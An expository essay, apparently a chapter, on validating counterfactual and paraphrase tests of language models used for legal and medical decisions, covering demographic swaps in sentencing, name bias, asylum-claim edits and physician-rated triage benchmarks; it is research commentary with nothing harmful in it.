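The models did so well partly because most contracts are conventional. They recovered nearly every term that was normal for its market, but only about 60% of the unusual ones. If they agree as closely on unusual contracts as on ordinary ones, they must all be choosing the same wrong term for many of the unusual terms they missed. A paraphrase test would find no changed answers in those cases. The hidden terms were also ones the parties had agreed on. Parties sometimes leave a gap because they could not agree, and then there may be no term to recover.

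Newer models seem to give more consistent answers when questions are reworded, but those answers do not necessarily agree more with the public's. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, 2026) collected new human answers to similar insurance disputes and tested GPT-5 with fewer forms of the question. Purushothama and colleagues report that, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to the changes but still did not correlate well with people's judgements. The gain in consistency may not extend to every model. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal problems in the language of calm and of distressed laypeople and found that the effect varied across three leading models, with the smallest effect close to zero.

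### When 60% of people say "covered"

Suppose 60% of the public would say John's policy covers the trampoline claim. What a model should answer depends on what the court wants from the model.

| What the court asks for | Right answer | When a change between wordings is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The share of people who would say "covered" | 60% | When the estimate moves by more than run-to-run noise |
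| What most people would say | "Covered", every time | Always |
| The reply of one randomly chosen person | "Covered" in 60% of runs | When the rate of "covered" changes |
| Whether the insurer must pay | Depends on how the law treats ambiguous words | When the law gives one answer for both wordings |

When 60% of the public would say "covered", a model that perfectly imitated a random member of the public each time would give different answers to two valid paraphrases $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of the time. It would therefore look very unstable on a paraphrase test. A judge who asked it once could not rely on its answer either, because 40% of its replies would contradict the majority. The best model for a judge who wants a verdict says "covered" every time, although this hides the disagreement. Asking the model what share of the public would say "covered" avoids this dilemma and lets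 the judge see that the word is contested.

The last row matters because courts don't simply adopt the majority's reading. In Snell's case, the appeal court was prepared to treat "landscaping" as ambiguous and read it in his favour, and he lost only because of his application. Under that approach, a policyholder might win even if only 40% of the public shared his reading, since such a split is a sign of ambiguity. A lawyer still has to decide what legally follows from a survey of how people understand the word.

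A counterfactual test that checks only the change in a model's estimate can miss a wrong verdict. Suppose adding a fact lowers the public's support for "covered" from 60% to 40%, which reverses the majority verdict. A model whose estimate falls from 95% to 75% matches the 20-point drop but still wrongly predicts a majority for "covered". *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) distinguishes matching the direction of people's judgements from matching their level, and points out that policymakers would probably rely on the level.

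A court also can't learn how divided the public is by polling many models, and a judge who saw the models agree could easily think a disputed question was settled. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were roughly in line with people's on average but clustered much more tightly. On a question about immigrant detention, a randomly chosen model's answer was higher than a randomly chosen person's 94% of the time.

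Small surveys can mislead too. If 60% of the public would say a claim is covered, about one in ten samples of 30 people will show only a minority saying so. Flips are easiest to judge on disputes where the survey result was lopsided, because neither sampling error nor a slight change of wording is likely to reverse a large majority.

Nobody yet knows how often people's answers on divided disputes would flip if the question were reworded. Everyone in the 2023 survey answered the same form of the question, "Do you think that the claim is covered", followed by the name of the coverage. Some would surely have stumbled over "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which Purushothama and colleagues accept is hard even for humans. Their flip rates therefore have no human baseline, unlike those in a medical study that put every version to physicians. Surveying all nine forms with the same number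 of answers for each would take about 12,000 people, unless each person answered more questions. A tester could begin with the disputes that split the first survey's respondents almost evenly.

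## Changing a party's race, sex or name

We don't need a survey to know that a thief's sentence should not depend on the thief's sex, as we do to find out what most people mean by "landscaping". The most common counterfactual test relies on that principle. The tester changes a party's race, sex or name, leaves the rest of the file alone and requires the same outcome. Researchers also run swaps like these on job applications, loan files and medical vignettes. Fluri and colleagues' bail test instead kept sex fixed and changed the criminal record.

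Changing a party's race, sex or name seems an easy test to validate, because equality before the law requires the same answer before and after the change, whatever the right answer is. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes two thefts in China of phones worth 4,000 yuan each. One thief got six months in prison and the other got nine, although Chinese law expects criminal judgments to be uniform across the country. The researchers decided against asking people to check their measure of consistency, because people would vary just as judges do. Swapping the thief's sex avoids this problem, because lawyers need only agree that the swap should make no difference.

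### Thousands of altered Chinese judgments

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions of the facts that covered 65 attributes. Some attributes describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity, religion and wealth. Others describe the lawyers, the judge or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. Each version contained a sentence like "Defendant is female", and the model had to act as a judge and give a prison term in months. The 16 models were mostly small or medium-sized, and none was newer than January 2025.

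The researchers' first measure, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which the model's output changes when the attribute changes. With the randomness setting at zero, it ranged from 7.5% to 58.8% across 15 models, with a median of 17%. Their second measure, bias, is a shift in one direction. They compared each case with its altered versions to estimate how much each attribute lengthened or shortened the sentence on average. They tested 96 values of the attributes at a 10% significance threshold, so chance would produce about ten significant results per model, but 14 of the 15 models had between 19 and 39.

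In Hu and colleagues' results, some models gave women longer sentences than men and others gave them shorter ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B gave women about 11% more, or four extra months on a three-year term, and GLM-4 Flash gave them about 6% more. Qwen2.5 72B and GLM-4 gave them 4% and 3% less. These figures don't fit well with the paper's summary that models responding to the defendant's sex generally treated women more leniently, as human judges do. A court would have to test the particular model it planned to use.

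Models whose predicted sentences were closer to those courts imposed also showed more biases. Hu and colleagues think these models had learned the patterns in real judgments, including the unequal ones. If so, court labels are the wrong ground truth for this test, because a model could match more of them by copying judges' unequal treatment of men and women.

The researchers tried to keep their pairs valid. When they changed the defendant's occupation, they left out bribery and similar crimes by officials, because occupation is part of those crimes. When they changed age, they left out defendants under 18 or over 75, whom Chinese law treats differently. The validity of pairs that change other attributes is still doubtful. GLM-4 gave sentences about 7% longer when a high court heard the case than when a primary court did. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so the model may have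 taken the court's level as evidence about the crime. The instructions told it to assume that there were no unmentioned sentencing factors, so this inference would be a mistake, though a different one from prejudice.

Inserted text can also contradict the rest of the file. If the file describes a theft in January and the new text puts the crime in summer, the model has to follow the new text and ignore the original date. Other insertions are just strange. GLM-4 gave prison sentences about 7% longer when the file said the judge had no savings than when it said the judge had a million yuan. This is a fault, because a judge's savings can't be legally relevant, but a court is unlikely ever to see it, because real files don't mention them.

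*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey of legal benchmarks, calls this work methodologically rigorous but notes that it covers only Chinese law. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 newer models as jurors in American criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. Wu kept the basic case fixed and varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement. The simulated jurors sometimes treated emotional appeals as signs of guilt. That is harder to call an error than responding to the defendant's sex, because jurors may properly consider how convincing a statement is.

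### Single flips and average differences

When Hu and colleagues raised the randomness setting from zero to one, the share of cases in which Qwen2.5 72B changed its output rose from 14% to 60%, but its number of significant biases fell by more than half. The model's answers had become noisier, not more dependent on the defendants' attributes. This noise changed more sentences and made consistent shifts harder to detect. The researchers did not subtract the changes that occur when the model is given identical text, so the inconsistency figures are weak evidence of prejudice. The fall in significant biases is equally weak evidence that randomness makes a model fairer.

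Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases twice, once with a man as the defendant and once with a woman, and 80 of the decisions flip. If the defendant's sex makes no difference, each flip is as likely to favour the man as the woman, so about 40 should go each way. If 60 favour the man and 20 the woman, the flip rate is still 8%, but the model favours men by four percentage points, and chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 100,000 tries.

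If most of the flips favour one sex, that is evidence of bias, because run-to-run noise should favour each sex about equally often. A single flip isn't evidence of bias, because noise could have caused it. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats any change of output between two versions that differ only in a trait such as sex as a "fairness bug". Such a flip may well be an error, but to call it bias, the tester has to show that sex caused it, which for a single case takes many runs of each version.

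A model can show no average difference between men and women and still be biased, since it might treat women more harshly in assault cases and more leniently in theft cases. A tester should therefore examine different kinds of case separately, and choose them in advance, because a search through enough subgroups will eventually find a gap by chance.

Comparing more than two groups makes noise look worse. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time to identical text. Two runs then differ 18% of the time, but the chance that six runs do not all agree is

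$$1 - 0.9^6 - 0.1^6 \approx 47\%$$

A tester who gives one file six names and compares the 47% disagreement rate among them with the 18% rate between two identical runs will see bias where there is none. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AgentFairBench* that they made this mistake in an earlier draft. Scores varied about 2.4 times as much across six groups as between two identical runs, and they took this for a substantial disparity, but the expected ratio is about 2.25 even when there is no disparity.

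They now shuffle the group labels within each set of matched files 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled labels produce average gaps as large as the real ones. After correction for multiple tests, four results remained statistically significant, all in hiring. In each, files with white men's names scored lowest, though the effect was small.

A tester can check whether such a test detects bias by planting a bias of known size. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, added artificial disparities to rankings of medical patients. Their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. Wang and colleagues altered the sentences in synthetic court data by known amounts, and their measure rose almost in step with the alterations. Planted disparities provide ground truth for the size of a disparity,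 but not for whether the law allows it.

### What a name reveals

Testers often change a name instead of stating a person's race, because models may refuse to answer or be unusually cautious when a prompt mentions race. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, put 40 names into 42 prompts and submitted each combination 100 times. Their main model was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. When they asked how much to offer for a used bicycle or car, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers to sellers whose names are common among Black Americans. In most scenarios, prompts with Black women's names received the least favourable answers. The gaps largely disappeared when the prompt included an estimated price or a similar figure.

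When the item was a house, some of GPT-4's replies assumed from the name that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Morla and colleagues found in their own check that the social class a name suggested tended to follow the race it suggested. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to complete a sentence by choosing between first names. Gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity and race.

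An old-fashioned name in a legal file could make a defendant seem older, and age can be relevant to sentencing. A tester can reduce this problem by stating the defendant's age and occupation in every version and using several names for each group.

A model that ignores names may still respond to other signs of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared names with dialect, explicit labels and other cues. In 32.4% of the comparisons on race, a single cue gave a result in a different direction from the majority of cues. Names rarely did so, but dialect did in six of nine comparisons. Court transcripts often record how people speak, so a tester who changes only the name may miss a bias triggered by the speech in the transcript.

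Newer models do better on name swaps, at least outside law. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five 2026 models job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests, although the study could have missed small effects. Being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 places in the rankings, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured.

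When the models were given identical applications side by side under different names, they ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. They don't show fairness either, because anyone would rank identical applications equal. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, in which each race appeared equally often at each level of quality.

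### Can a tester change only race?

The sociologist and legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann thinks the usual interpretation of these swaps rests on a mistake about what race is. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she criticises what she calls the "counterfactual causal model" of discrimination, in which race is like a drug in a clinical trial. A researcher compares two people who are identical except for race and counts any difference in how others treat them as discrimination.

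Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears make-up to see how New York treats him as a white man. She accepts that make-up, or a different name on a job application, avoids the practical difficulty of changing a person's race. But she objects that the model reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. She and most social scientists hold that racial categories came out of slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law, and that this history gives the signs their meaning. The categories also affect what a person's other characteristics mean, so there may be no "otherwise identical" person to compare.

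Suppose a criminal file records that police stopped the defendant three times without charging him. If he is a Black man in a heavily policed neighbourhood, the stops may show little more than where he lives. If the tester changes only his race, to white, a reader may reasonably suspect from the same stops that the police had some particular reason to stop him.

Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that, like "brutality", both describes and judges an action. She argues that applying it requires knowing what the social category consists of and what fairness requires given that. In one example, an employer dismisses a pregnant woman and says the reason is her need for physical accommodations, not her pregnancy. Comparing her with a man who needs the same accommodations would be a mistake, because needing them is part of what pregnancy involves. Kohler-Hausmann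 calls this a constitutive explanation, one that refers to what makes up the category.

Defenders of audit studies, which send out matched applications under different names, reply that the researcher changes the *perception* of race, not race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. An employer forms an impression from the name, and the researcher can change that impression without changing anything else in the application. American courts have asked similar questions, as in a decision quoted in Phenomenal World (2019) on whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same".

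The reply works particularly well for language models, because the file is the only information the model has about the defendant. A swap measures how the model responds to the changed words, and Morla and colleagues claim no more than that. Salinas and colleagues conclude from the same point that their results may help to show disparate impact (the American legal term for a practice that disadvantages one group without a sound justification) but not disparate treatment (treating people differently because of race). Kohler-Hausmann thinks this distinction fails if it depends on separating race from things that merely accompany it.

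Measuring how a model responds to a change in a party's race, sex or name doesn't establish that the response is wrong. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. In criminal sentencing, equality before the law makes a similar belief a rule, so her argument doesn't invalidate the test there. It is a stronger warning about what the test misses, such as a model that adds six months for a postcode where most residents are Black. That model will pass every name swap because the postcode stays the same.

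A tester could also change the facts that depend on race, such as the postcode and the number of police stops. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) does this in response to Kohler-Hausmann's critique. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries both methods, changing only the sensitive characteristic or having a language model also revise the other facts it predicts would differ. The second method may produce a more believable person, but the tester can no longer assume that the outcome should stay the same, because some of the revised facts may be legally relevant. It also relies on a language model's account of how race or sex affects a person's life, and on Kohler-Hausmann's view, working that out requires sociology and moral argument.

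### An asylum claim in eight versions

In asylum law, a protected characteristic can be the reason a claim succeeds. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group.

> Sara, a nurse, left her country's state religion and became a Christian. The police held her for two days and told her that next time would be worse. She fled and asked for asylum.

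Suppose the judge believes her and correctly grants asylum. The table lists seven edits to the claim.

| Edit | Outcome | Who can say so |
|---|---|---|
| Sara's name becomes Leila | Must stay | The law on equal treatment, once someone who knows the country confirms that both names suggest the same community |
| A woman hears the case instead of a man | Must stay | The law on equal treatment |
| Sara becomes a man called Samir | May change | The court, from evidence about how the country treats male and female converts |
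| Sara becomes a Buddhist instead of a Christian | May change | The court, from evidence about which converts the country punishes |
| Sara never left the state religion, but the police believe she did | May change | The court, from evidence about what the police would do |
| Sara never left the state religion, and the police never held her | Must change to refusal, unless she has another ground | The Convention, as national law applies it |
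| Sara is also a citizen of a second country that would protect her | Must change to refusal | The Convention, which expects her to seek that country's protection |

Of the possible edits, changing the judge comes closest to the real disparities in asylum courts. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) treats a decision as unaffected by bias if similar cases get the same result under a different judge or political climate. Asking a decision-maker about its principles is a poor substitute for such a test. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), GPT-3.5's output stated that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but its decisions in the experiment slightly favoured female applicants.

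In the edit where the police are mistaken about Sara's religion, she may still qualify as a refugee, because refugee law generally protects people whose persecutors wrongly attribute a religion to them. A tester therefore can't switch her religion and assume that the claim should be refused. Her claim depends on how the police perceive her, much as defenders of audit studies say that what matters is how an employer perceives an applicant.

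Courts can also disagree about how changing a party's sex should affect the outcome. If Sara had fled a forced marriage, her claim might depend on whether women in her country count as a "particular social group", and courts in different countries have disagreed about when they do. Changing her sex might then have to reverse the outcome in one country but not in another. A tester has no authority to settle this and should record which country's law each pair assumes, and as of what date.

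The tester can still make the uncertain edits useful by adding facts. Suppose both versions include a report, which the judge accepts, that the country imprisons male and female converts for the same term and treats them alike in prison. Changing Sara to Samir should not then change the outcome. The edits that should lead to a refusal would catch a model that ignored religion and granted asylum to a woman with nothing to fear.

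## Clinical triage: asking physicians about every version

The table of edits to Sara's asylum claim depends on lawyers working out in advance which changes should affect the outcome. Medical researchers have tried the more direct method of giving every version of a case to both human experts and models. If a rewording changes the model's decision but not the experts', the model has probably made a mistake. If the experts' decision changes too, the rewording may have altered the case. Researchers have used this method mostly on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and what kind.

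### A trial run with medical students

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) expanded 200 patient descriptions into 800. The originals were messages from cancer patients, health questions from Reddit and exam-style cases. Language models swapped or removed the patient's gender in the messages and Reddit posts, or made the patient sound hesitant or excitable. They also turned the exam-style cases into conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and then into summaries. Three people read each description and answered three yes/no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in to be seen, and whether the patient needed a test, a referral or some other medical resource. Four models answered the same questions.

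The human readers were 36 medical students, though the paper calls them clinicians. They agreed with each other only a little better than chance, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, which researchers usually call fair. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore had good reason not to score the models against the students' answers.

After reading a summary instead of the original, the students recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' recommendations hardly changed. The students may have been responding sensibly to different information. In one published example, the original describes a 45-year-old man with a rash, but the summary leaves out his age and sex and adds that he has no known allergies, which the original never mentions. A model that gives the same answer to both versions may have missed the difference.

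The researchers also concluded that gender and tone affected the models more than the students, but their measure makes this hard to accept. They used mutual information, which captures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to another. It is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer, however stable they are, and the models in this study recommended tests for almost everybody and self-care for almost nobody. A model that recommends a test for 98% of patients and never changes its answer between versions scores 0.14 bits, while a person who recommends one for half of the patients and changes a fifth of the answers scores 0.28 bits and so looks more stable.

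Other figures in the paper suggest that the excitable tone affected the students a great deal. On self-care for the 50 cancer patients, the students' majority matched the models' majority in 38% of the original cases and 94% of the excitable ones, a difference of 28 cases. Most of the models hardly ever recommended self-care for these patients, so most of the change must have come from the students' answers. The students may have had good reason to answer differently: in one rewrite, a patient who had nearly fainted now also asked whether to go to the emergency room.

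### Ten physicians and five models

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (which shares its main title with the insurance study by Petersen's team), Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with qualified physicians and gentler rewrites. The benchmark has 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years of experience, read 2,454 of these versions, covering 671 cases. Three physicians read each version and answered the same three triage questions, producing 7,356 sets of answers.

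The researchers first excluded cases where gender matters medically, such as pregnancy and prostate cancer. GPT-4o then wrote the new versions, swapping or removing the patient's gender. In the cancer messages and Reddit posts, it also changed the tone, adding words like "really" and "very" to make it "colourful" or phrases like "I think" and "maybe" to make it uncertain. For example, one patient's arms "sometimes hurt" after a sneeze in the original and "really sometimes hurt" in the colourful version.

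The majority answer of the three physicians who read the original case was counted as correct for every version of it. The table shows accuracy against that answer, averaged over the three questions. The colourful-tone column comes from the paper's separate results for the two sources with tone changes, and compares the same cases before and after the change.

| Who answered | Accuracy on originals | Change under colourful tone, in points | Average change over all four edits, only where the physician majority held, in points |
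|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | −5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −16 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −5 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −13 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −4 | −1.3 |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the originals, but its accuracy fell twice as much as theirs under the colourful tone. Llama's accuracy fell no more than the physicians' did. MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, was the most consistent of the five and also the least accurate. Always giving the more common answer to each question would have been perfectly consistent and scored about 84% or 85%, so MedGemma's consistency is not a reason to prefer it.

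Some of the models' changes were dangerous. In one case, a cancer patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week and asked whether this was a side effect of the treatment. In the uncertain version, the patient mentioned "some" difficulty and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. Most of the physicians wanted to see the patient and order tests in both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations for the uncertain one. In another case, hesitant wording about stomach pain led all five models to recommend a test that most of the physicians thought unnecessary.

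### Physicians marking their own answers

The physicians' 90.5% is not comparable with GPT-4o's 91.7%, because each physician's answer helped to decide what counted as right. Suppose three physicians toss coins. They all agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise two of the three match the majority, so on average each one scores

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 75\%$$

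On any other version, new coin tosses would match the original majority only 50% of the time. The rewording would appear to lower the physicians' match rate by 25 points, even though they had ignored the text.

Real physicians are far more reliable than coins, so the effect is smaller for them, but it still makes them look more accurate on the originals and more sensitive to every edit than they are. After a gender swap, they scored 88.2% on average. If gender was irrelevant, that is probably a better estimate than their score on the originals of how often one physician agrees with the majority of three others. GPT-4o's lead on the originals would then be about 3.5 points instead of 1.2.

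The paper also leaves unclear how often the physicians disagreed. With three physicians, each answer that differs from the majority comes from a separate two-to-one split, so an accuracy of 90.5% means that they split on more than a quarter of the questions. The paper's figures for agreement between physicians imply that they split on about one in ten. These rates can't both be right if they describe the same readings.

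Some physicians must have seen more than one version of the same case when the versions differed in tone, although the paper says none did. The paper reports five versions of each of these cases and three readings of each version, which makes 15 readings per case, but only ten physicians. At least five readings of each case must therefore have come from someone who had already read that case. If those physicians remembered their earlier answers, the study understates how much tone affects physicians.

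### Keeping the cases where the majority held

A rewrite might accidentally change a case's clinical content, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the cases in which the physicians' majority gave the same answer to the original and the rewrite. They applied this filter separately to each question and each kind of edit, which removed 9% to 27% of the cases. In the remaining cases (last column of the table), the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points.

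The filter cuts GPT-4o's loss under the colourful tone from about 10 points to about 5. On whether the patient should be seen, roughly half of its loss came from the 26 of 223 cases in which the physicians' majority had also changed. Only the second set of readings could show that GPT-4o had mostly moved in the same direction as the physicians, because its new answers were scored as wrong against the original label.

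However, the filtered result is nearly worthless as a comparison between physicians and models, because selecting the cases in which physicians did not change guarantees that they will look stable. This would be true even if the physicians tossed coins. Two panels of three would reach the same majority in half of the cases, and in those cases each physician would match it 75% of the time on both versions, for a change of zero. Keeping only the cases in which GPT-4o gave the same answer twice would likewise make GPT-4o look perfectly stable. The share of cases that the filter removed is more informative about the physicians than the 0.8 points.

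That share is hard to interpret because different physicians read the two versions. If each physician would give the more common answer 70% of the time regardless of wording, two panels of three would still reach different majorities in 34% of cases. So some of the removed cases were probably valid pairs on which physicians disagree. To measure this disagreement, the researchers would have needed a second panel to read the original text, just as Bellibatlu and colleagues submit identical text to a model twice. A fair comparison would also use one panel to choose the stable cases and another to measure how much physicians' answers change on them.

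The filter works better as a check on the models. In the remaining cases, at least four of six readings support the same answer, so a model that moves away from it has probably made an error. DeepSeek and Qwen did this often. But the fall in accuracy doesn't measure how often a model flips, because corrections offset new errors. A model that corrects five answers and spoils six has flipped eleven times, but its score drops by only one answer. MedGemma's accuracy fell by 1.3 points, yet it could have flipped many answers in both directions.

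An appendix to the paper calls the remaining loss a "conservative lower bound" on how sensitive the models are to surface wording. The evidence does not support a claim that strong because, as the paper's limitations section explains, an unchanged yes or no does not show that two texts are clinically equivalent. Someone who "might have almost passed out" has given weaker evidence than someone who almost passed out, though a careful physician would want to see both. A model that sends one of them home has made an error, because a valid pair needs only the same right answer, not the same meaning. But the error may come from poor handling of weak evidence rather than sensitivity to tone.

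DeepSeek's scores also look oddly uniform across the rewrites. On whether the patient should be seen, it scored 83% on the originals and between 59% and 62% on all four kinds of rewrite, although swapping "he" for "she" is a much smaller change than rewriting the tone. It is worth checking whether the similar drops have a common cause, such as a difference in how the researchers processed the original and rewritten files. Bellibatlu's team found the fault in their withdrawn benchmark by noticing a similar lack of variation.

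### Later tests, and other questions to put to physicians

All five models were out of date by the time the study appeared. Newer models still change their answers, though the evidence comes from different tasks. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* compared assessments of dental X-rays with and without details of the patient's background. The diagnosis changed in 14.1% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 3.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of those changes may be random variation between runs.

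Rewording a case can also bring a model's advice closer to that of experts. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared models' advice on brain aneurysms with a specialist team's decisions. Gemini recommended intervention significantly more often than the team when the case was written in the third person, but not when the patient told the story.

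Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, needed less work from physicians. They tested OpenAI's consumer health service, which ran on a small version of GPT-5, on 60 cases with 16 versions each. Three physicians set the right level of urgency for each case before the test. They chose a single level for half of the cases and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half, the "edge" cases.

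Some versions added a remark from a friend or relative, saying, for example, that it was nothing serious. In the edge cases, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. A tester who expected identical answers would have reported 32 errors, but the physicians had already accepted the new answer in 30 of them. Such a shift can be arbitrary without being an error, as in Hart's hard cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) also set acceptable alternatives in advance, which raised the share of ChatGPT-5.5's advice that counted as correct from 77.3% to 88.7%.

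Setting the answers in advance also revealed errors that a paraphrase test would miss because the responses were fairly consistent. In 28 of the 32 responses about a severe asthma attack, ChatGPT Health wrongly recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.

The disadvantage of this approach is that nobody rereads the altered versions, so the researchers have to be sure that their edits don't change the right answer. That assumption is reasonable when the edit is a friend's remark in fixed wording, but riskier when a language model has rewritten the whole text.

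Another option is to ask physicians whether the facts have changed, rather than what they would do. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam questions in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices. Twelve fairly small open models scored about 10 points lower on the patients' versions. In one case, the clinician's version contained the phrase "no hallucinations", and eight of eleven models chose the right form of dementia. In one patient's version, this became "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of the eleven chose a form that typically involves hallucinations.

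Three physicians rated 300 of the retellings, and in 900 ratings they never reported an omitted or altered fact. But when Singh and colleagues asked three language models to list anything added, the models found clinically relevant additions, such as a home remedy, in 79% to 94% of the patients' versions. The models under test lost about as much accuracy on retellings with few additions, so the additions probably don't explain the result. The physicians may have been right that no facts were omitted or altered, or they may have been skimming. Including some retellings with deliberate mistakes would have shown which.

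*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses automated checks instead, including a language model that checks whether the diagnosis and medical records are unchanged. This is much cheaper, but the checking model may miss the same subtle changes as the model that wrote the paraphrase.

### What the legal version would cost

Nobody seems to have given lawyers every version of a set of reworded cases. If three lawyers decided each version of 500 cases, with an original and three paraphrases per case, they would need to do 6,000 readings. The medical students needed about five minutes per description, but a legal file takes longer, and Klerman and Spamann allowed their judges 50 minutes. At an hour per reading, the work would take 6,000 hours and cost $1.2 million at the $200 an hour that the American physicians received.

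No lawyer may see two versions of the same case, so each case needs 12 different lawyers. In a team of 12, each lawyer would work 500 hours, or about three months full-time; in a team of 60, each would work 100 hours. The tester should also give every original to three more lawyers to measure how often two panels disagree about identical text. This adds 1,500 hours and raises the minimum team to 15.

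Asking lawyers about every version would show the tester which rewordings change their decisions. In one version of the roof dispute, Dana "agreed" to mend the roof, and in the other, Lee "hired" her to do it. If most lawyers given the first version excuse Dana and most given the second make her pay, the tester has reason to suspect that the versions are not equivalent. With only three lawyers per version, chance alone could produce that difference in a single case, but the lawyers could also explain their decisions in a few lines, as Klerman and Spamann's judges did. If the lawyers in the second group mention that Dana was being paid, the pair is faulty.

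The study would also provide a kind of human baseline, because lawyers and models would decide the same texts. The baseline would apply to panels rather than individuals because, as in the framing experiments on judges, the study would not show any particular person changing their mind.

Filtering the cases as Gourabathina and colleagues did would cause more trouble in law than in medicine. Suppose half of the 500 cases are clear, so that each lawyer gives the usual answer 95% of the time, and half are hard, so that each lawyer does so only 60% of the time. Suppose also that wording makes no difference to anyone. A panel of three reaches the usual answer in 99.3% of the clear cases and 64.8% of the hard ones. The chance that all four panels agree is

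$$0.993^4 + 0.007^4 \approx 97\% \quad \text{for a clear case}$$

$$0.648^4 + 0.352^4 \approx 19\% \quad \text{for a hard one}$$

The tester would keep about 243 clear cases and 48 hard ones. The filter would discard four fifths of the hard cases, although every pair in the set was valid, and the model would be tested mostly on cases where few people need its help. A better method is to keep all the cases and compare the lawyers' average answers across versions. With 250 hard cases, this could detect a wording effect of about five percentage points, but it could not identify which cases were responsible.

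The lawyers might also change their decisions for bad reasons. The defendant's character apparently swayed the judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment. A tester who used those judges to validate the pair would have concluded from their differing decisions that the edit altered the case, and thrown the pair out. The test would then have missed the same prejudice in a model. Physicians who treat men and women differently would create the same problem for the gender swaps. Expert readings are therefore better evidence about paraphrases, where the tester wants to know whether the meaning has changed, than about swaps of details that are already legally irrelevant.

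The 6,000 hours of reading also wouldn't show who should win. If all 12 lawyers excuse Dana, they may share a mistake about the law. If they split six to six in every version, the tester learns that the wording is probably harmless, but not whether Dana is responsible for the carpet.

A smaller study could start with the models' flips. Suppose a model flips on 60 of the 500 cases. The tester could randomly choose one flipped pair from each of these cases and one pair from each of 60 others, then have three lawyers decide each version without knowing which group it came from. That takes 720 hours instead of 6,000. Two other lawyers could then read each pair side by side and mark any difference that might matter in court. The tester could mix in some deliberately faulty pairs to check that they are reading carefully.

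## Tax rules and precedents: relations fixed by the law itself

In some areas of law, a tester doesn't need lawyers to read every pair of cases, because the law fixes how the outcomes must relate. Blind taxpayers in the United States, for example, get a larger standard deduction, the amount most people subtract from their income before calculating their tax. A blind person should therefore never pay more income tax than a sighted person whose return is otherwise the same. A tester can check this without knowing the correct tax for either person, and without an answer key like the one Klerman and Spamann wrote for their traffic accident.

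### Sixteen relations for a tax program

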